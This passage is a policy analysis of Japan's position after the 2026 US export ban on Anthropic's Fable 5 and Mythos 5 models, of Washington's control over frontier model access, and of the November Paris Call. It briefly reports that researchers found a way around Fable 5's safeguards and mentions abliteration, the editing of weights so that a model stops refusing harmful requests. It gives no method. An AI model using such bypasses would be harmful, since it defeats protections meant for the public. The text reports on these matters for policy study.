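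An ally's institute or bank could be a trusted partner, but this sequence already meant that it would normally receive the model after the American government. The order contains no separate provision for allies.

The order also moved decisions away from CAISI, J-AISI's usual counterpart. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would determine which models were covered. The Treasury and the NSA would design the framework with the cybersecurity agency CISA. The Commerce Department would only be consulted, through the director of NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI. J-AISI had met CAISI staff for two years, but those contacts were of limited use if intelligence and finance officials made the decisions.

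Trump's order explicitly did not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under a different law.

### The ban of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 about three days before the ban. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has safeguards and was open to the general public. Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards removed, and Anthropic offered it to a more limited group.

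The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone rather than sort its customers by nationality.

The immediate cause was a reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass them, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in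 the Miami Herald.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the demonstration the company had reviewed revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. American and British government testers and several private organisations had tried for thousands of hours to break Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a method that worked universally. Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually, so it also monitored use and kept customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks.

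Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models under a law with a transparent and fair procedure. But it argued that withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow weakness set a standard that would stop almost all new releases if applied to every developer.

### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which limit what American companies can send abroad. The bureau can send a single company a letter requiring a licence for a particular export. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, such an "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Lawfare found this legal basis at least plausible on its face, unlike the government's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

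Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence users from a defined group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied it to nationals of every country, including Japan, a treaty ally outside that group. He also cited a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. In a letter dated 18 June, members of the House of Representatives asked whether his department had followed the statute's consultation and public notice process (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

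A more basic question is whether any export took place. Suppose an engineer from a bank in Tokyo visits its New York branch and asks Fable 5 to check a program. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But the engineer receives only an answer, not the model's weights or code. The bureau wrote in 2016 that seeing an item briefly does not necessarily release its technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

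The government could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities. The Harvard essay answers this with a comparison to ordinary software. An expert can, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed export rule excludes that version. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make an answer from Fable 5 an export.

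This objection seems strong when applied to foreigners inside the United States. The government has a stronger case for users in Tokyo, but it would still have to show that Anthropic sends them technology and not only a service. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the government withdrew the controls a week later. The withdrawal left the legal question open, so Japanese companies cannot assume that the government lacks the power to issue another such order.

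Greenberg Traurig called the ban the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model, and warned that it could affect companies with no Anthropic account of their own. For example, a Japanese manufacturer using an American sales program that sent questions to Fable 5 could have lost that function overnight.

### Japan during the ban

Four days after the order, Katayama said that Japan had not yet received a precise official explanation from Washington. In the Financial Services Agency's transcript of 16 June, she was less worried about the lost access than about the possibility that three days of worldwide release had already made attacks more likely. She had asked the American side whether the risk had increased but did not yet have a definite answer, so Japan had to allow for the worst case.

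Katayama also asked for treatment on a "most-favored basis" if Washington controlled what information companies could disclose. In trade policy, this means terms at least as good as any other country's. Japan was therefore asking to be in the first group of allies to receive access and information, not for the United States to open the models to everyone.

The ban may not have ended Japanese users' access to Mythos Preview, which they had received before Mythos 5 existed. Anthropic wrote that its other models were unaffected. Katayama did not confirm that the users still had access, but said that Japan was still setting up its testing environment, so a suspension would not necessarily be a major problem at that stage.

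Japanese officials meanwhile turned to other suppliers. Katayama said a second company, apparently OpenAI, was still running tests with Japan under a limited release, and she wanted to speed them up. OpenAI's chief technology officer was in Japan that day, as was Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, which was working with OpenAI on defensive AI. According to the Financial Services Agency, Katayama met an executive from Google's parent company, Alphabet, on 24 June to discuss CodeMender, a tool that finds flaws and writes fixes. *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026) reports that the three largest banks had become eligible that month for tools from several developers, including Google.

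Having several American suppliers protects a bank against a dispute between the US government and one company, but less against a general American policy, since the government had coordinated OpenAI's offer too.

On 18 June, the chair of Japan's banking lobby said that lenders might have to suspend cash machines and online banking if advanced AI seriously threatened the system, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026). The next day, the government's draft revision of the AI Basic Plan stressed the same danger.

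Japanese companies kept working with Anthropic. In June, NEC, Anthropic and eight financial institutions started an initiative on using AI in financial services, according to Telecompaper's *NEC, Anthropic and eight financial institutions launch AI collaboration initiative*. The initiative concerns secure and accurate AI for ordinary business, which companies could pursue with the Claude models that remained available.

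In the last full week of June, the Tokyo company Sakana AI launched a Japanese alternative called Fugu, which coordinates several existing models and matches Fable 5 on benchmarks. Sakana AI did not train a frontier model of its own. *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026) describes both Fugu and a tool from the Chinese company 360 Security that finds software flaws.

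Fugu suggests that a Japanese developer can get close to the frontier without paying to train a giant model. But such a system depends on other companies' models. If some of those were American, another US order could cut off access to them. Sakana AI could replace them more easily than a customer with a single supplier could, but Fugu's performance might fall.

### How access returned

The US government reversed the ban in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions, many of them large corporations. This first step did not extend to foreign users. On the same day, OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limiting it to a small group of vetted partners, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*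 (2026).

On 30 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Anyone in Japan could then use it again.

Mythos 5 did not return to foreign users on the same terms. Anthropic was still working with the US government to expand access through Project Glasswing, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The legal ban on exports had ended, but the government still influenced who could use the model. Neither Anthropic nor the Japanese government appears to have announced when Japanese institutions first received it.

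| Model | General availability | Japanese access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners only, from April | Government and several financial institutions, from 2 June |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected customers only | Some financial institutions, from late May |
| Claude Fable 5 | Public, except from 12 June to 1 July | The same as for other users |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Limited release; more than 100 US organisations from 26 June | No date announced |
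| GPT-5.6 | Small group of vetted partners at first | Not disclosed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Some US organisations at first | None at first |

Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Constellation Research pointed out that the government had no set process for such approval. A Japanese bank planning its defences therefore could not know what an American developer would have to prove next time, or how long approval would take.

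### From testing models to choosing users

The 2024 agreements let the US institute test models and recommend improvements, but the companies decided when to release a model and to whom. In 2026 the government began to influence both decisions. On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which companies and other organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) says that under a programme called Gold Eagle, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme, Daybreak, needed government approval for their lists of partners.

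The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this. Both may be partly right. The June executive order did not require developers to submit a list, but Anthropic had just lost two models for 18 days, and any developer that refused could expect trouble.

In a Daiwa Institute of Research report published before the ban, *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?*, the Japanese economist Miho Tanabe (2026) used Mythos as an example of AI models becoming strategic assets. At that point, Anthropic itself was limiting access because of the model's abilities. By July, a Japanese bank seemed to need approval from both Anthropic and the American government to use the model.

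The policy began to affect testing by allies in September, when the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from the British testers and offered it only to American organisations, although it said it was coordinating with the government to give domestic and international partners access as soon as possible.

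This was a loss for Britain, whose institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, but it did not last. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain had worked closely with the US government to keep its early access. He added that the institute had received Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had not released to the public because of safety concerns, according to Japan Today. Britain kept its access by negotiating with Washington, although its testing arrangements were with the companies.

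Japan had less to lose than Britain, because J-AISI has never announced a test of an unreleased American model. The British institute tests models before others receive them, while Japanese banks and cybersecurity officials use them as customers or partners. Japan's gains in May and June also came from a particular relationship between two finance ministers, and those gains do not give J-AISI a role in testing the next model.

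### The October task force and Trump's statements

Trump's own statements about AI have been mixed. On 14 September he called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", the Washington Examiner reported. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. His selection fits the pattern of the preceding months, when security officials took a larger part in decisions about frontier models. It may make cooperation with Japan harder for the public to follow, since intelligence agencies publish less than NIST does.

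Reuters reported that in early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". By then his administration had stopped the export of two models and asked companies to withhold others from an ally's testers. Trump apparently does not count such decisions about individual models as regulation. They can affect Japan more than a general rule would, because under a general rule Japanese banks would at least know in advance what to expect.

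### Security at home and defence abroad

The US argument for getting access first is reasonable for a short period. A model that finds flaws faster than people can repair them is most dangerous just after its release. American hospitals and banks will be safer if they can check their systems for a few weeks before criminals have the same tool. Japan also benefits when the flaw is in a product both countries use, because the supplier can send the repair to customers in both.

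Theft is also a real concern, and the September advisory on distillation named Fable 5 as a target. But the problems it described, resellers and shared subscriptions, come from general public access, so excluding a supervised Japanese bank with a known list of users does little to stop distillation.

The allied argument is strongest for software that only Japanese institutions run. American testers are unlikely to examine a program that a regional bank in Japan wrote for its own accounts, so the bank needs the model itself or a Japanese partner that has it. The bank or its partner may have to wait for a licence, but attackers do not. American defenders had a similar complaint in June, when the shutdown frustrated customers in cybersecurity and technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

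Nationality was a poor test of risk. As written, the 12 June order would have allowed a criminal in Ohio to keep using Fable 5 while stopping a security engineer at a Tokyo bank. The approach Katayama described in May, which requires institutions to meet a threshold for trustworthiness, would deal better with both theft and misuse. It would also give Japan goals to work towards, such as secure computers and cleared staff.

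It is harder to judge whether Fable 5 was dangerous enough to justify an emergency order. Anthropic had a commercial reason to call the weakness minor, but it also gave technical reasons that others could check. The government did not include its evidence in the letter, and even Katayama could not find out in the first days whether the risk had increased. An ally that has to protect its own banks needs that information quickly, whether or not it receives the model.

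A review of up to 30 days, as in the June executive order, would probably do Japan little harm. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was months behind the American frontier, so there would still be time for repairs after a delay of a few weeks. An open-ended delay would be much riskier, and the reported September request contained no deadline. The Technology Prosperity Deal does not promise Japan access to any model, so when Katayama asked for most-favoured treatment in June, she had little more than Bessent's assurance to rely on.

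## The November 2026 Paris Call and Japan's position between the US, the EU and the UK

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting on AI risks that about 50 politicians, company heads and researchers joined in Paris or by video. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary who had promised Japan access to Mythos, took part, but the United States did not sign the resulting declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Japan probably signed it, and six days later it also signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration on supply chains. Japan may be trying to depend less on Washington, or to bring Washington and Europe together. It may also sign such texts because they are not binding and it is not yet equipped to do much more.

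### What the signatories promised

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains three commitments, on evaluation, responsibility and sharing information about incidents. The Dutch government has published the full text on Government.nl.

Governments, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They would focus on misuse, such as cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and on loss of human control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for material such as red-teaming protocols and benchmarking tools.

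A standard format would help J-AISI. Different test settings had led to different scores in the International Network's pilot exercise, and a standard format could require each institute to record its settings. But the signatories did not decide what the format would contain or who would run the repository.

On responsibility, developers made fairly specific promises to disclose the known risks of their models and to have a way of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They made a much weaker promise on outside testing, which was to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with existing arrangements. Anthropic and OpenAI, which both signed, could therefore continue to give J-AISI no early access without breaking their promises.

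Developers also acknowledged the danger of abliteration, which means altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They wanted to address this danger while preserving the benefits of open weights for research and innovation. Japanese companies that build on Chinese open-weight models have an interest in both goals.

The signatories committed to ensuring "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Japan had no binding safety standard for frontier models in November 2026, so this commitment had little to apply to there. The bill the government was drafting that month would change this. Governments also recognised that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. A Japanese hospital group suing an American developer would benefit from a clear rule, but the declaration does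 not contain one.

Finally, the signatories committed to sharing information and to reporting and warning of dangers. They saw value in classifying incidents the same way and in telling one another promptly about serious cyber incidents, failures of control and early signs of serious harm. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. However, the signatories did not agree to set up a standing system for such warnings, only on the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". If French officials learned that criminals were using a new model against hospitals, they would have good reason to warn Tokyo but no agreed deadline or procedure.

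Japan contributed to much of what the Paris Call builds on. The text lists the Hiroshima process first among earlier efforts, ahead of the company commitments from the Seoul summit and a UN Security Council meeting on AI in September 2026. The signatories also recognised that the International Network can help make evaluation methods and results comparable. The United States belongs to both the network and the G7, two groups the text relies on, but declined to sign.

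Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth, and also points out that it has no shared risk limits. The criticism is fair, because the declaration contains no thresholds, deadlines or penalties and creates no secretariat to follow up. Even the voluntary Hiroshima code has a questionnaire and an organisation that publishes the answers. The promise to be able to shut down models during internal use is still worth having in writing, because the public learns little about what developers do with a model before release.

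### Who signed

The official lists differ on Japan. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, names six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

Press reports differed from the Dutch list. Stanciuc still counted six countries on the evening of 10 November. A day later, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* ("Japan's prime minister calls for more AI safety but does not agree to international rules") that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had not signed.

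The Dutch list is probably right. It is the later of the two official lists, and the Canadian page says the declaration is open to new endorsements and "being updated". The Canadian text also seems to be an earlier version. The word "verification" is missing from its sentence on urgent priorities but appears in both the Dutch copy and the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Journalists who worked from the first list would have missed any country that joined afterwards.

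The time difference may explain a late Japanese signature. The French presidency posted the text at 8:35 p.m. in Paris, which was 4:35 a.m. the next day in Tokyo.

Some doubt remains because the Dutch list omits the Tokyo developer Sakana AI, which both the Canadian government and Stanciuc include among the companies. The Japanese government does not appear to have announced that it signed. Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) reports what Takaichi told the meeting but does not mention a signature. *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), from the British Prime Minister's Office, does not mention one either, but the office published it more than two hours before the French presidency posted the text, so the omission means very little.

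Takaichi's remarks, at least, were close to the declaration. She described cyberattacks and loss of control as new security challenges from the most advanced AI, and said international cooperation was essential because the effects cross borders. She also wanted countries to discuss how to encourage innovation while dealing with risks.

Among the companies, Microsoft and Mistral signed alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. Google and Meta did not, and neither did China or any Chinese developer.

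### The February 2025 statement

Paris had hosted a much larger AI summit in February 2025. In its closing statement, signatories pledged to develop AI in an open, inclusive and ethical way. Cepaz's *Statement at Paris Summit re inclusive AI* (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. Japan signed, as did China, India, Germany and South Korea.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the British government cited concerns about national security and "global governance". US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill a transformative industry, and that governments should put "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety.

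Comparing the two Paris texts with the San Francisco Declaration shows how unusual Japan's position is. The middle column follows the Dutch list.

| Government | Paris statement, February 2025 | Paris Call, November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States | No | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | No |
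| Canada | Yes | Yes | No |
| Germany | Yes | No | No |
| India | Yes | No | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | No |

If the Dutch list is right, Japan is the only government in the table that signed all three. This looks like a policy of joining every group, but none of the texts is binding, so signing required little of Japan.

Britain's change of position makes Japan's signature less risky. If Britain, one of Washington's closest security partners, could sign without an open quarrel, Japan could expect to do the same. The Paris Call is mostly about security and testing, which suits Britain because it has a large testing institute, whose expertise the prime minister has offered. Britain also plans to put AI at the top of the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027, and to advance work on international AI standards.

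### What Japan takes from each model

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and attaches legal duties to the higher levels. Japan has adopted some of the act's vocabulary but not its duties. Japanese ministries drew on EU texts when they wrote the principles in the AI Guidelines for Business, and NTT bases its own risk levels partly on the act. Exporters must comply with European law on sales in Europe, but Japan's AI Promotion Act has no risk tiers. Under the working group's November outline, new duties would depend on what a model can do, not on whether a school or a power station uses it. The Osaka company with the insurance model could therefore face European duties when it sells the model in Lyon but not when it sells the same model in Japan.

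Japan got the idea of an evaluation institute from Britain and the United States. Britain has since also given Japan test results, such as the finding on GPT-5.5 that Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama cited in May 2026. Japan copied the form of Britain's institute long before it considered paying for one of similar size, and it has far less early access to models than Britain does.

Japan has taken voluntary guidance from the United States, translated it, compared it with its own and used it to write its testing guides. Both governments also prefer to promote AI before regulating it. Japan's own advisers recommended a light-touch law because AI was spreading slowly in the country, so Japan did not simply copy this preference from the United States.

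Japan may have borrowed a little from the EU, the UK and the US to stay on good terms with all three, but domestic needs could also explain each choice. Japan has many exporters, few frontier developers and companies that have been slow to adopt AI, so it would probably have wanted European paperwork, British test results and American guidance anyway.

### Talks with France, India, Germany and South Korea

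Japan's 2026 agreements with other countries are better evidence, because diversifying suppliers is one of their stated aims. On 1 April, Macron and Takaichi set up a high-level dialogue on AI during Macron's visit to Tokyo. Their joint statement, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers international governance in line with the Hiroshima process and calls for resilient, diverse and trustworthy AI supply chains.

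According to the foreign ministry's summary (外務省, 2026), the two leaders urged their countries' companies to work together on a wider range of AI models, especially for more languages, and agreed to cooperate on dual-use (civilian and military) technology. They also wanted to help developing countries build up their own AI. Sakana AI signed a memorandum with Current AI, an initiative for AI in the public interest.

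The Japan-France High-Level Dialogue on AI first met in Paris on 19 June, a week after Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. According to *1st Japan-France High-Level Dialogue on AI* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026), officials met among themselves and then held a session with companies. SoftBank and Sakana AI attended.

The talks with India also began in April. On a visit to New Delhi in early July, Takaichi agreed with Prime Minister Narendra Modi to hold them regularly and to cooperate more on data centres and semiconductors, according to *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (2026), a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo in the South China Morning Post. Such dialogues aim to reduce reliance on the leading American and Chinese companies and promote Japanese ones abroad, according to the report.

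Germany followed on 28 October, when Takaichi and Chancellor Friedrich Merz agreed to create a similar dialogue and to coordinate on holding an AI summit in Japan, according to News On Japan's *Japan and Germany Agree to Launch New AI Dialogue Framework*.

The cooperation with South Korea is more technical. At their workshop on 8 and 9 October, J-AISI and its Korean counterpart compared ways of evaluating models across languages and cultures. The Japanese side presented JAI-Trust, its project to build Japanese safety benchmarks. It has eight groups, on bias, risks from conversations with AI, false information, risks in particular fields, jailbreaking, data leaks, agents and security. Korean testers have to solve the same problem in their own language, so the two institutes could save each other work. However, 春夏冬 points out that J-AISI's announcement mentions no signed agreement and no plan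 for further joint work.

Japan also has trade disputes with the EU, so Europe is not an easy alternative to the United States. On 5 November, Japanese and French officials resumed their regular talks on communications policy in Tokyo after almost two years, with AI security on the agenda (日本時事新聞's *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催 AIセキュリティや量子技術を議論* (2026), "Japan–France ICT policy talks held in Tokyo"). The same day, Takaichi telephoned Macron and expressed strong concern about a planned EU law to support European industry (日本時事新聞's *高市首相、マクロン仏大統領と電話会談 EUの「産業加速化法案」に強い懸念を伝達* (2026), "Prime Minister Takaichi conveys strong concern over EU industrial bill"). A week earlier, the Japanese economy minister had complained that European incentives for electric cars could hurt Japanese manufacturers.

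### Hedging against Washington

In foreign policy, a government hedges when it maintains ties with several powers so it can cope if one lets it down. This usually has a downside, perhaps a higher price from a second supplier or friction with its main ally. Without such a downside, hedging is hard to distinguish from ordinary diplomacy.

The June ban gave Japan an obvious reason to diversify its AI suppliers. Kyodo links the ban to the risks of relying on foreign AI, and the second AI Basic Plan includes a warning against depending too much on any one country or company. The dialogues with France and India were a natural place to look for other suppliers.

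However, Takaichi and Macron agreed on their dialogue six days before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and more than two months before the ban. In late March the *Nikkei* newspaper gave a different motive, reducing dependence on China (Seo, 2026, *Japan and France to Cooperate on Dual-Use AI Technologies*). By July Kyodo was naming American companies as well. The ban may have extended a policy aimed at China to the United States, or the two news organisations may simply have stressed different things.

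Japan had also given up very little by early December 2026, and had not reduced its cooperation with Washington for the sake of Paris or New Delhi. During the same months it joined a $1 billion research partnership with the US Department of Energy and signed the San Francisco Declaration. When access to Anthropic's models became uncertain in June, Japanese officials turned mainly to other American suppliers. France and India had no comparable model to offer for finding flaws in a bank's software.

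### Japan as a bridge

Japan may be trying to keep the United States and Europe talking, mainly through the Hiroshima process. Japan's communications ministry counted 59 countries and regions in the process's Friends Group by November 2025. In February 2026, Takaichi told India's AI summit that Japan would host the group's ministers in Tokyo the next month, according to Adnkronos' *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March* (2026). An action plan followed in March.

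The best evidence for this view is a 2026 G7 text, which the communications ministry (総務省) published in Japanese. In it, members praised the revised Hiroshima reporting framework and welcomed the Friends Group's action plan. The Trump administration, which did not accept the Paris Call, presumably accepted this language, because G7 texts normally need every member's agreement. Washington and the Europeans can therefore still agree on some matters through Japan's own process, as long as the text is voluntary and favours innovation.

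A summit in Japan would be the obvious next step. Macron backed the idea in April. On 10 July, Takaichi told her minister for AI, Kimi Onoda, to arrange with other countries for Japan to host one soon, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Takaichi raised it again at the Paris meeting, where she linked it to cooperation under a "free and open Indo-Pacific", a phrase the US government also uses. Japan does not appear to have announced a date.

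So far, other governments have done more than Japan to bridge these differences. France got American developers to sign a declaration that their own government rejected, and it included Bessent in the discussion. It also chaired the G7 digital ministers' meeting of 20 October, which produced a chair's statement on frontier AI safety and raised the option of a high-level expert group (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, "G7 digital ministers: chair's statement on frontier AI safety"). Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. No public evidence shows that Japan has persuaded the American government to accept a commitment it would otherwise have refused.

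### Caution without capacity

A less flattering explanation is that Japan joins so many talks because they take few resources. Signing a statement or holding a dialogue takes a few diplomats, while testing an unreleased model takes specialists and secure computers that J-AISI largely lacks. On this view, Japan's position between the US, the EU and the UK is mostly a side effect of having little to offer any of them in a closer partnership.

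Takaichi acknowledged part of the problem at the July meeting. She called for a stronger J-AISI and for a review of the AI Promotion Act and related rules so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI. She also wanted to bring in outside technical experts and give the government an organisation comparable to those of other countries.

J-AISI has tested how well models can develop attack code, scoring them out of 16. According to 春夏冬, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22, and the institute judged the open-weight models' ability to be limited. Signatories of the Paris Call have agreed to publish this kind of result in a common format. The testing is also very different from the questionnaires and guides of J-AISI's first year.

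Lack of capacity explains more of Japan's conduct than the other two readings do. It accounts for the many non-binding texts, the workshop with no follow-up plan and the reliance on British findings. But a merely cautious government would probably not have started drafting penalties for foreign developers while its banks depended on them for help against cyberattacks. Lack of capacity also does not explain the French agreement's emphasis on a choice of suppliers.

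### Evidence that would separate the readings

Procurement would be the clearest evidence of a hedge. If the Japanese government paid a power company to run a French or Japanese AI system alongside an American one that found more flaws, the only good reason would be fear of losing the American system. More dialogues and memoranda would be much weaker evidence, because they fit all three readings.

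Japan's draft law could be another test if Washington objects to it. An objection is quite possible, because CAISI's tasks include defending American companies against burdensome foreign rules. A government that had hedged successfully could pass the law and count on other suppliers if American companies delayed releasing their models there. One that was acting as a bridge would look for a compromise, such as a single incident report that Tokyo, Brussels and Sacramento would all accept. If Japan weakened the law to protect its access to American models, its other partnerships would not have given it much independence.

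The planned summit will be the most direct test of Japan's role as a bridge. If American and European leaders signed the same promise on incident reporting there, Japan would have achieved something that France did not. It would not be an achievement if the United States accepted the text only after the hosts had removed every commitment. If the United States attended without signing, the summit would be much like the Paris meeting.

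The government's planned expansion of J-AISI should show how far limited capacity has held Japan back. If the larger institute sought joint tests with CAISI and its British counterpart, published its results and asked developers for early access, the earlier reticence would look like the result of a staff shortage. If it had enough staff and secure computers but still mainly wrote guides, the caution would have to be deliberate.
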